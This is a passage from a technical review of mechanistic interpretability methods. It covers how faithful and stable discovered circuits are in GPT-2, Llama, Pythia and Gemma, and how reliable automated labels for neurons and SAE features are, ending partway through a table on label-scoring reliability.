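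Searching for a circuit on more varied prompts helps with coverage, but the resulting circuit can combine several mechanisms. In an experiment by Rai and colleagues on Llama, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks clearly use different mechanisms. A search on an equal mixture of both tasks returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Nearly all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. High faithfulness on varied prompts therefore doesn't show that a circuit implements a single algorithm.

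Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts on which the same connections matter before searching for circuits. Their method largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other. For the other pairs, it did not consistently do better than a random split.

### When the model is wrong

GPT-2 small gets nearly all IOI prompts right, which makes it hard to tell a circuit that imitates the model from one that merely does the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the prompts the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong. The model preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 new IOI prompts. A rule that always gave the right name would agree with the model on the other 99.1% but explain none of its errors.

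The tests covered the original IOI circuit and three circuits produced by automated methods: ACDC, Edge Pruning and EAP-IG, a refined form of attribution patching. The results in the table come from replacing all activations outside the circuit with average activations.

| IOI circuit | Size | Same answer when GPT-2 is right | Same answer when GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
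| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, random guessing would match half of GPT-2's errors. Three of the four circuits matched far fewer, because they usually gave the right name where GPT-2 gave the wrong one. The original circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 in the same test. All three automated methods were designed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes, so their design did not favour correct answers.

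The result also depends on the choice of ablation. When activations from individual three-name prompts replaced the averages, the original circuit matched 40.6% of the errors but only about 91% of the right answers. Random noise would push both figures towards 50%, so this isn't clearly a better match.

Small margins don't explain why the original IOI circuit agrees with the model more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. If the model barely prefers one name, a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can change the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched 805 of the 884 IOI errors with correct answers for which the model's margin was nearly the same, within 0.1 logits. On the matched prompts, the circuit still agreed with 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the wrong ones.

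Zhang and colleagues ran the same analysis on five combinations of model and science-question set from the MIB benchmark, and on subtraction in Llama-3.1. Errors were much more common in these tasks, at up to 41% of the discovery set. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Google's Gemma-2 matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones, even though 38% of the discovery examples were errors. A lack of errors to learn from therefore can't be the whole cause of the gap. For Llama on the same questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of right answers with margins similar to those of errors. It matched more of the errors themselves (54.9%), so the problem in this case was close calls. For Gemma on easier questions, however, the gap was still 15 to 21 points at several circuit sizes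 when the right and wrong answers compared had similar margins.

Results on the docstring task were mixed. The small model in that study is wrong about 35% of the time. With average activations, the original docstring circuit matched 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its wrong ones, while a circuit found with EAP-IG matched 65.6% and 69.4%. A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's errors as well as its right answers, although the EAP-IG circuit missed about a third of the right answers. The greater-than task was not tested this way because Hanna and colleagues had reported that GPT-2's top answer was always valid, which leaves no errors to reproduce.

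### Restoring the missing heads

If the IOI circuit fails to reproduce GPT-2's errors because it lacks certain parts, adding those parts should fix this. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each a particular head at a particular position, using a separate set of 60,000 prompts. They chose 63 and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 prompts not used in the search, including 225 that GPT-2 got wrong. The share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with GPT-2 on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

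Two controls show that the gain depends on which missing parts were added. Adding random parts, in similar numbers and arrangements, raised error agreement to between 17% and 41%. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, until it lost as many right answers as the larger circuit did, raised agreement to only 20%. The 75% figure is based on only 225 errors, so its margin of error is about six points either way. On another 5,200 prompts, right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit the researchers had set themselves.

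The added parts also help explain some of the errors. For example, GPT-2 wrongly ranks "Courtney" above "Sara" as the next word after "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". Some of the added heads carry information about the object, which alters the signal that the S-inhibition heads use to steer attention away from the repeated name. When the researchers replaced only that information with information from a prompt about a snack, the right answer returned in 107 of the 137 cases where the larger circuit had reproduced an error that the original circuit had not. This fits the earlier finding that the original circuit's accuracy depends on the object, though it doesn't show which property of a bone matters.

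The repair enlarged the circuit from 26 heads, each at one position, to 89 combinations of head and position. A circuit that reproduces the model's mistakes may be too large to describe in a sentence. Simpler repairs did worse. When the researchers gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on right answers.

### Simplified heads on unfamiliar data

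Explaining a circuit requires finding the right parts and working out what each one does. Researchers often do the second by simplifying an attention head, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified head still behaves like the original on new kinds of data.

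Small two-layer transformers learned to close each bracket in a nested sequence with the right type. The attention head in the second layer was then simplified, using activations from 1,000 training sequences. With only four of 32 dimensions kept, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it, so someone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

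Another simplification, which forced the head to put all its attention on its top-scoring token, erred in the opposite direction. It barely changed the output on unfamiliar patterns, but it did slightly better than the original model on sequences with deeper nesting than the model had seen in training. A simplification can therefore match the original model on one kind of new data but not on another.

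The results were similar for four-layer models that the team trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a head that resembled an induction head. When the models had to repeat a word from earlier in the code, simplifying this head left 75% of predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java caused no noticeable loss. Friedman and colleagues think that using more varied data when simplifying would help in some cases. It may not always be enough, because the method starts by discarding the directions that vary least, and these can still be important on unusual inputs.

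### Greater-than by another method

The greater-than circuit has also been checked independently with a different kind of test. Hanna and colleagues had found that certain MLP neurons raise the probability of years after the start year and lower the probability of earlier years. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. The transcoder is a network that rewrites the output of the model's MLPs as a few active features out of 589,824. The question was whether a method that starts without knowledge of this finding would reproduce it.

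The features Goodfire found on one prompt largely held up on others. Goodfire identified the most influential features on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and then measured their effects for about 100 other start years. Several of the top features favoured later years, and the text that activated them most also contained larger numbers in sequence, in one case including prices and percentages.

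The details match less well. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues studied respond to the start year, as any mechanism for "greater than" must. Goodfire's highest-ranked feature promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it can promote 62 even when the start year is 90. Another feature contributes only when the start year is 11, which looks more like a memorized case than a comparison. Others promote even numbers or multiples of five. Goodfire suggests choosing features from a single prompt may have included some irrelevant ones, and averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner result.

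The replication therefore supports the claim that GPT-2's MLPs promote later years, but it doesn't show how they combine to make the comparison. Because it kept the same template, it tests the method more than whether the finding holds on other prompts.

### What would have caught each failure?

A larger sample would have prevented only some of these failures. When the stated algorithm is wrong, as with "discard the repeated name", researchers need prompts on which the algorithm's output should differ from the model's. Nainani and colleagues exposed the problem with only 200 prompts of each kind.

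A circuit can lack dozens of useful components and still score well on the task, so finding missing components requires a different check. Researchers can change one detail of the prompt at a time, including details the explanation treats as irrelevant, and look for changes that affect the model's answer but not the circuit's. The object in an IOI sentence is one such detail.

Sample size matters most for rare inputs. GPT-2 makes an error on fewer than one in a hundred IOI prompts, so a test set of 200 would contain about two errors. Collecting a hundred errors would take more than 11,000 prompts, unless researchers deliberately looked for prompts that cause them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also derive a formula for how many prompts it takes to bound such rare failures.

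Averages can hide a failure even when the test set has plenty of examples. The original IOI circuit reproduced one in seven of the model's errors, and the enlarged circuit reproduced three in four. But overall agreement with the model rose by only 31 prompts out of 26,000, or 0.1 percentage points, because the enlarged circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its right answers.

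## Does a second sample of prompts give the same circuit?

The tests in the previous section ran a finished circuit on new prompts. Another check is to repeat the search on a new sample of prompts and see whether it returns the same circuit. It often doesn't, although the two circuits may work equally well.

Most fast search methods keep the connections with the highest average scores. This makes the result fragile, because a tiny change in one average can move a connection across the cut-off and change the circuit.

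Suppose a search keeps the top 200 connections, and the true average scores of the 200th and 201st are 0.100 and 0.099. Suppose also that each score varies independently between prompts, with a standard deviation of half its average, which is typical of exact scores in GPT-2 small. A sample of 100 prompts will then rank these two connections in the wrong order about 44% of the time. Using 100 times as many prompts lowers this to about 8%, but many other connections may score nearly the same as the one at the cut-off.

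Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either. For two circuits of 200 connections that share S of them,

overlap = S ÷ (400 − S).

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. To reach it, two circuits of 200 connections each must share about 178, since they then have 222 distinct connections between them and 178 ÷ 222 ≈ 0.80. Sharing 150 gives only 0.6, and sharing 100 gives 0.33. In very small circuits, a single difference lowers the overlap much more. If two circuits have five connections each and differ in one, their overlap is 0.67.

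### Redrawing and rewording the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured this overlap for GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one trained to follow instructions. They used EAP-IG to search for circuits for IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. They resampled each dataset 100 times by bootstrap and repeated the search each time. They also tried new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrases.

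The paraphrase test left out verb agreement because that task's prompts were so simple. The last column of the table therefore averages only the five combinations of model and task that went through all three tests.

| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap, as reported | Mean overlap, same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 |

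The bootstrap result is good evidence of instability, but comparing it with the rewording result doesn't show that rewording is harmless. Rewording the prompts appears to change a circuit less than redrawing the same prompts does, yet a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a new sample of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits for the standard Llama model gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, while the circuits from new datasets did so on only 15%. Redrawing the prompts seems unlikely to cause such a large gap by itself, so the tests probably differed in other ways too.

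Some of the least stable circuits also barely worked. In GPT-2 small, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the model on 11% of IOI prompts, with a mean overlap of 0.67, and on 8% of agreement prompts, with a mean overlap of 1.00, which means every redraw produced the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models, but the Llama circuits may have been too small. In a comparison of search settings on the instruction-trained version, the circuits had between 3 and 33 connections. Small size is a weaker explanation for the greater-than results, because the Llama circuits matched the model on 79% of those prompts and still had an overlap of only 0.42 and 0.33.

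Fast approximations add noise to the scores. With plain attribution patching, the standard deviation of a connection's score often exceeded its mean, whereas with exact scores it was about half the mean. When the standard deviation doubles, researchers need four times as many prompts for the same precision. If an approximation is consistently wrong about a connection, adding prompts won't correct the error.

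The choice of settings can matter more than the sample. For the greater-than task in the instruction-trained Llama, EAP-IG found a circuit of 10 connections with one setting and 28 with another. The two circuits shared only three connections but performed almost identically, differing from the model on 20% and 19% of prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the same task. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

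### A better estimator, and a stricter test of wording

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of drawing a new sample of prompts separately from the effect of rewording them. For each task, they started with about 10,000 prompts, took four samples of 1,000, used each sample to search for a circuit, and compared the four circuits in pairs. They did this one template at a time, so the wording stayed the same. They used two sizes each of the language models GPT-2 and Pythia.

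They found that part of the instability came from EAP-IG itself. The method takes small steps from the altered prompt to the ordinary one, averages the slope over them, and multiplies it by the activation's total change. This goes wrong if the activation changes a lot in some steps and little in others. Their replacement, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), pairs each slope with the change that happened in the same step:

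CEAP score = sum over steps of (slope × change in activation).

Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first step, where the slope is 1, and by 1 in the second, where the slope is 5. The output rises by 9 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 14, which is also the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope of 3 by the total change of 10 and gets 30.

Across the models and tasks, CEAP circuits from different samples overlapped as much as or more than EAP-IG circuits did. CEAP takes about the same amount of computation. Its circuits weren't consistently more faithful, though, so its main advantage is that its results are more repeatable.

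To study wording, Wu and colleagues compared the circuits for single prompts and found the two groups of verb-agreement templates with almost no overlap between their circuits. A circuit from one prompt can even reverse the model's preference on another. When they ran the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on "The teachers the parent", the intended verb form trailed by 22 percentage points, whereas the full model gave it a 12-point lead. The circuits for the two prompts had 712 and 754 connections and shared about 164.

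Overlap between templates is sometimes well above zero. In small models trained on Python code, Wu and colleagues looked at circuits for choosing the right closing quotation mark and for telling "else" from "elif". Average overlap between templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the model and task.

These results seem to contradict the paraphrase overlap of 0.80, but the studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues left verb agreement, the task where Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap, out of their paraphrase test. Méloux and colleagues also compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If two datasets contain similar mixtures of sentence patterns, their averages can be nearly identical even when each pattern uses its own connections. The size of the rewording also matters, because some of the agreement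 templates differ in grammar as well as vocabulary, and a model may well need a different way to find the subject in each.

### Different connections, same behaviour

Two circuits with different connections might still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Each input contains a sequence of unrelated words such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and the model should continue with D. They sorted words into four bands by how often each word occurs in Pythia's training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran 75 searches using ACDC, one for each of three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 1,050 sequences per search.

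| Pythia model | Overlap, same band, new sample | Overlap, different bands | Benefit that carries over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The first two columns are almost the same. Most of the difference between circuits appeared as soon as the researchers drew a new sample, and changing the band had a small but statistically clear effect. In the largest model, an overlap of 0.385 corresponds to two circuits of 200 connections each that share only 111. So a thousand prompts with identical structure weren't enough to determine which connections ACDC selects.

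The samples were enough to find circuits that work. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a circuit on test sequences from another sample of the same band, it kept between 99% and 102% of its accuracy. To test different bands, they started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found only in one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. The last column of the table gives the ratio of these two gains. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only about one point.

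They also swapped activations between sequences from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, and whether the two sequences came from the same band made almost no difference. Removing any one circuit almost entirely stopped the model from copying. If the model had several complete and separate mechanisms for copying, it should still have been able to copy after losing one. The circuits therefore seem to be different selections of parts from one mechanism.

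Redundant connections can explain why the selections differ. Suppose two connections carry the same information. ACDC removes connections one at a time, so whichever it tests first looks unnecessary because the other still carries that information. Once the first is gone, the second becomes essential. Small differences in the prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps.

The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the others. Still, someone who studied only common words would have found a noticeably worse circuit for rare ones.

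A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a real one. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model had to copy the answer from the prompt, and another meant it had to recall the answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the later layers broke only the copying, and disabling the MLPs broke only the recall, so the two rules used different parts of the model. This time the same search and comparison gave a very different result, with an overlap of 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

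When the researchers varied word frequency, subject–verb agreement gave similar results to copying. In four of the five models, circuits had no statistically reliable advantage on the frequency band they came from, and in the fifth the advantage was about two percentage points.

This is strong evidence, but only about word frequency in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The positive control shows that the method can detect two cleanly separated mechanisms in a toy model, but mechanisms in a pretrained model may overlap much more. ACDC also kept or removed each connection for the whole prompt at once, so the test could miss a difference between two bands that used the same connection at different positions.

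### Are unstable circuits one mechanism or several?

Wu and colleagues argue that models use redundant algorithms, with different circuits for different templates. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different connections aren't enough evidence of a different mechanism. Both can be right, because changing the grammar may change the required computation, while changing only the words in a fixed template does not.

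Low overlap occurs in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative. When Rai and colleagues did this for reworded tasks, most pairs of circuits failed to transfer in at least one direction. This is stronger support for Wu and colleagues' claim about wording than their own overlap figures, since their paper gives only one detailed example of a circuit that failed on another prompt. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found good transfer between circuits with an overlap below 0.4, so the near-zero overlap in the agreement task may exaggerate how different the mechanisms are.

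Matching overall accuracy isn't enough either, because two circuits could each be right 80% of the time but fail on different prompts. Mahale varied the analyst's choices on a grid and even found circuits that were functionally uncorrelated. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits on individual examples. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were right or wrong together on 78% to 93% of examples, and pairs from different bands agreed at least as often as pairs from the same band. This supports a shared mechanism, but on up to 22% of examples, whether the answer was right still depended on which circuit the search returned.

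Bayat Makou and colleagues are careful about what causes the variation. Their data show that searches are noisy and that several small circuits can do the same job, but don't prove that the intact model uses several independent routes. Testing that would require disabling the alternatives separately and together.

### The reference prompts are a sample too

The average activations that researchers substitute when testing a circuit also come from a sample of prompts. Miller and colleagues found that this sample affects the IOI circuit's faithfulness score, reported as 87%. They reproduced that figure by averaging over about four prompts, and the score rose as they added more.

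They attribute this to traces of particular names that remain in an average over a few prompts and push the model towards particular wrong answers. A large reference sample cancels these traces out and removes the information more cleanly. They also suspect that the original study used fewer reference prompts than intended, because the public code divides the requested number among the templates. More data removes this kind of noise but also moves the score away from the published one.

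Other choices change what a test measures rather than its precision. The IOI circuit is described as a set of connections, but the 87% figure comes from a test that ablated whole heads, which left many unlisted connections in place. When Miller and colleagues ablated every connection outside the circuit, average faithfulness came close to 150%. Bayat Makou and colleagues took a similar shortcut in the copying study. Besides the connections that appeared in all five conditions, they kept every other outgoing connection from the same parts of the model, which inflated accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

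Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. If activations outside the circuit are replaced with zeros, even the information that the next word should be a name is lost, so the circuit has to supply it. An average over similar prompts preserves that information, and the circuit only has to select the right name. These are different tasks with different best circuits, and a larger sample of prompts won't remove the difference.

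### Keeping only the connections that recur

If every search returns a somewhat different circuit, one response is to keep what the circuits have in common. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for the thresholds used to trim an attribution graph. The method trims the same graph under several settings and gives each connection a stability score:

stability = settings that keep the connection ÷ all settings tried.

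The consensus circuit contains only connections with a score of 1. If each setting is stricter than the last, the consensus is the same as the circuit from the strictest setting, as happened on all 70 prompts in one test. Parekh therefore used some settings with strict limits on parts and loose limits on connections, and others with the reverse.

Across 50 prompts for Google's Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B, the consensus was about one-fortieth the size of the set of connections that at least one setting kept. It still accounted for about 80% to 90% of the total influence in the graph. Because influence is a sum of estimated effects, Parekh also ran a patching test on 20 prompts. Copying the activations of the consensus parts from another prompt moved the output 57% as far towards that prompt's answer as copying all the candidate parts did. Copying the same number of random parts moved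 it 20% as far.

CIRCUS is a cheap way to find out which connections depend on an arbitrary threshold. But each graph describes a single prompt, so a score of 1 says nothing about whether the connection would matter on the next prompt. (Certified Circuits, a separate method, addresses stability when the data change.)

Requiring a connection to recur every time can also be too strict. In the largest Pythia model, the connections found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy on the copying task, while those found in at least three kept nearly all of it. If two routes are interchangeable, and some searches find one while others find the other, this requirement excludes both.

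### Comparing scores without a cut-off

Researchers can also skip the cut-off and compare all the scores. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) ranks every connection by its average effect and then calculates the correlation between two rankings, so a connection that slips from 200th to 201st place barely changes the correlation.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with separate rankings for 64 subtasks, one for each combination of number lengths from one to eight digits. Subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 formed about five families, such as sums where both numbers have the same length and sums where the first is longer. These families matched differences in performance. The model did better when the longer number came first. For some pairs of lengths, reversing the order changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points,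 which shouldn't happen if the model had learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

In this case, the instability between subtasks is a finding about the model. An analyst who pooled all the sums would get a more stable average and miss it. The evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't show that switching between circuits causes the errors. The number of families depends on a cut-off, though the scores don't. With the cut-off at a correlation of 0.4, there is only one family, and most of the splits happen between 0.58 and 0.79. However, Sun checked the grouping with a plot that uses no cut-off, and the same groups appeared.

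### When the score prefers the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption made so far that a search with perfect averages would find the best circuit. When researchers replace the activations outside a circuit, the parts inside it receive inputs they would never get in the intact model. A circuit might score well because it works well on these inputs, rather than because it reflects how the model normally works.

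Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by the divergence between the circuit's probabilities and the model's. They measured behaviour on another 100 prompts, for most tasks by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, including the model's mistakes. Among circuits from four automated methods on IOI, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms, the more faithful circuit scored worse on behaviour in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

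Some reversals are to be expected, because divergence and matching answers are different measures, and a hundred prompts can't reliably show which of two almost equally good circuits is better. But many of the gaps were large. In a separate experiment, the researchers made circuits by randomly swapping parts of known ones. On greater-than, with zeros as replacements, the circuit that scored better on faithfulness was the worse of the two 53.4% of the time, by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

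This explanation was tested on 100 cases in which the wrong preference persisted. Restoring some of the signals from the intact model reversed the preference in 96 of them. The changed inputs therefore contribute to the problem, but because the cases were selected, they can't show how often this happens overall. The behaviour test also replaced activations outside the circuit, so it doesn't show how the undisturbed model behaves either.

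### What more prompts can cure

More prompts of the same kind reduce random error in the scores and in the reference averages. A better estimator, such as CEAP, can achieve some of the same improvement without more data. Researchers could test how much of the instability is random error by repeating the search with larger and larger samples. If sampling noise is the only cause, the overlap between circuits from separate samples should approach 1. If the overlap levels off at, say, 0.6, other causes account for the remaining difference.

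Prompts with different wording can reveal that a model uses several mechanisms, but averaging over those prompts will blend the mechanisms. When connections are interchangeable, the choice between them can remain close to arbitrary however large the sample. Researchers still have to choose the threshold and the type of ablation, and a larger sample won't correct a score that rewards the wrong circuit.

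How much this matters depends on the claim. The claim "these 200 connections are the mechanism" fails if a second search finds a different 200 that work as well. But the claim "the model copies by finding the earlier occurrence and repeating what came next" can still hold, because it doesn't depend on which redundant connections the search kept. In the copying study, most of the heads known to carry out these steps were in the part that all the conditions shared.

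## How much text does it take to say what a feature means?

In a circuit study, researchers start from a task and look for the parts of the model that carry it out. To label a single neuron or SAE feature, they look for what it responds to, usually in a sample of ordinary text instead of prompts written for a task.

To label a feature, researchers run text through the model and record every token on which the feature fires, meaning that its activation is above zero. They collect the excerpts where it fires most strongly, and a person or a language model names what these have in common. Google's PAIR research group describes this as a common way to label SAE features. To score the label, researchers typically have a language model use it to predict where the feature will fire in other excerpts, then compare the predictions with the real activations.

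The labeller and the scorer use few excerpts. Bolukbasi and colleagues read ten sentences per neuron from each collection of text. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label on ten excerpts: five with the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random.

### What the strongest excerpts leave out

Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 of 10 million tokens, and a labeller reads the 20 strongest excerpts, which cover 0.2% of the firings. If the top 1,000 firings are all about coffee but only a third of the other 9,000 are, all 20 excerpts will be about coffee, although the label "coffee" fits only 4,000 of the 10,000 firings. Reading the 500 strongest excerpts would give the same impression.

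Precision is high if the feature fires only on the concept, and recall is high if it fires whenever the concept appears:

precision = firings on the concept ÷ all firings

recall = firings on the concept ÷ all appearances of the concept

In the example, precision is 40%. If the text mentions coffee 16,000 times, recall is 4,000 ÷ 16,000 = 25%. Researchers can't measure recall by reading more excerpts where the feature fires, because the other 12,000 mentions aren't among them. They have to collect text that mentions the concept and check how often the feature fires.

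Many scoring methods measure only precision or only recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats. The label "animals" has perfect precision because it fits every firing, and the label "dogs" has perfect recall because the neuron fires on every dog. Asking people whether a label fits the strongest examples therefore favours labels that are too broad. Generating new examples from the label and checking whether they make the neuron fire favours labels that are too narrow.

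Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 scoring methods. In one, they deleted half the marks that show where the concept appears, which makes the concept too narrow. In the other, they added as many wrong marks as there were right ones, which makes it too broad. A usable score should drop in both checks, but only five of the 18 did so reliably.

Correlation was one of the five, if the inputs were a uniform random sample. It dropped for 99.9% of the units tested after the researchers added wrong marks. But it dropped for only 60% when they used 25 inputs from the strongest 0.2% and 25 random ones, a mix like the one behind the GPT-4 scores, because small random samples rarely include a rare mistake. If the concept appears in one input in 1,000, the added marks are also wrong on about one input in 1,000, and 25 random inputs have only a 2.5% chance of including any of those wrong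 marks.

### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured precision and recall for the GPT-4 labels. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each label and write a sentence containing each one. To measure precision, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and checked whether the label covered it.

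Average recall was 64% and average precision was 50%. (Both this paper and the one by Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires.) One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

GPT-4's own scores were no help in telling the better labels from the worse ones. Their correlation with the new measure was −0.1, although a weak correlation is less surprising among labels that all scored above 0.8. Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that five random excerpts include one is

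1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%,

so the scorer will almost never see the mistake.

The labels did even worse in a causal test. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, copying in their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so the labels had missed neurons that mattered. But Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer, so part of the problem may be labeling neurons one at a time.

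### A coffee feature that fires on coffins

SAEs are meant to provide better units than neurons. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined published SAE features for Llama 3.1 8B, labeled by OpenAI's o4-mini.

Some labels held up well. A feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Even this feature had imperfect recall, since it did not fire on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema".

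The feature in the paper's title is a different one, in layer 29. It is labelled "references to coffee", but it fires on "coff" more generally, including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's firing therefore agrees with its effect on the output, and the label is wrong. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin" in most text, so a labeller could easily read 20 excerpts without seeing the word "coffin".

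Ronge and colleagues found similar problems with other features. One labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on the exposure of a photograph, and one labelled as being about Morocco fired on other words containing "mor". They chose their examples by hand and had no large corpus to test them on, so we can't tell from the study how common such labels are, but a few well-chosen sentences were enough to expose the bad ones they found.

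Absorption causes a different kind of error, in which a feature doesn't fire where it should. SAEs are trained to use few active features at a time. Suppose one feature stands for words beginning with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but the SAE can use one fewer active feature by including the first-letter information in the "short" feature. The first feature then fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". Its strongest excerpts all fit the label, and its other firings may too, so only a recall test, such as a list of words beginning with S, would reveal the gap. Absorption matters most if someone uses the feature for monitoring, because the words it misses can be ones that nobody thought to check.

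### Other text, other excerpts

The BERT study, in which neuron 221 seemed to stand for song meanings in one collection and historical events in another, also included a control. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's strongest examples, the strongest examples for a random direction in the model's activations, or sentences drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of those with randomly drawn sentences.

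So a clear pattern in the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly is poor evidence that the neuron is special, because random directions produce patterns that are just as clear. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are then likely to be near each other, and nearby sentences usually have something in common.

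They also looked beyond the strongest examples, checking for pairs of a neuron and a word whether the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of pairs within a single collection, but only 7.4% in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. A few directions may therefore have a meaning that holds everywhere, while many have one that holds only within one kind of text.

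Even taking a second sample from the same text can change how good a label seems. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly labelled and scored SAE features, changing one step at a time. They used about 250 features per experiment and 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each of four corpora. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that a feature always gets the same score, and a value near 0 means that we can learn almost nothing about a feature from its score.

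The table gives results for two of their four scoring methods. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict the activation at each token. In detection, it uses the label to identify which sequences make the feature fire. Each cell gives the reliability for Pythia-160M, followed by that for the larger language model Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| The excerpts drawn | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
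| The corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

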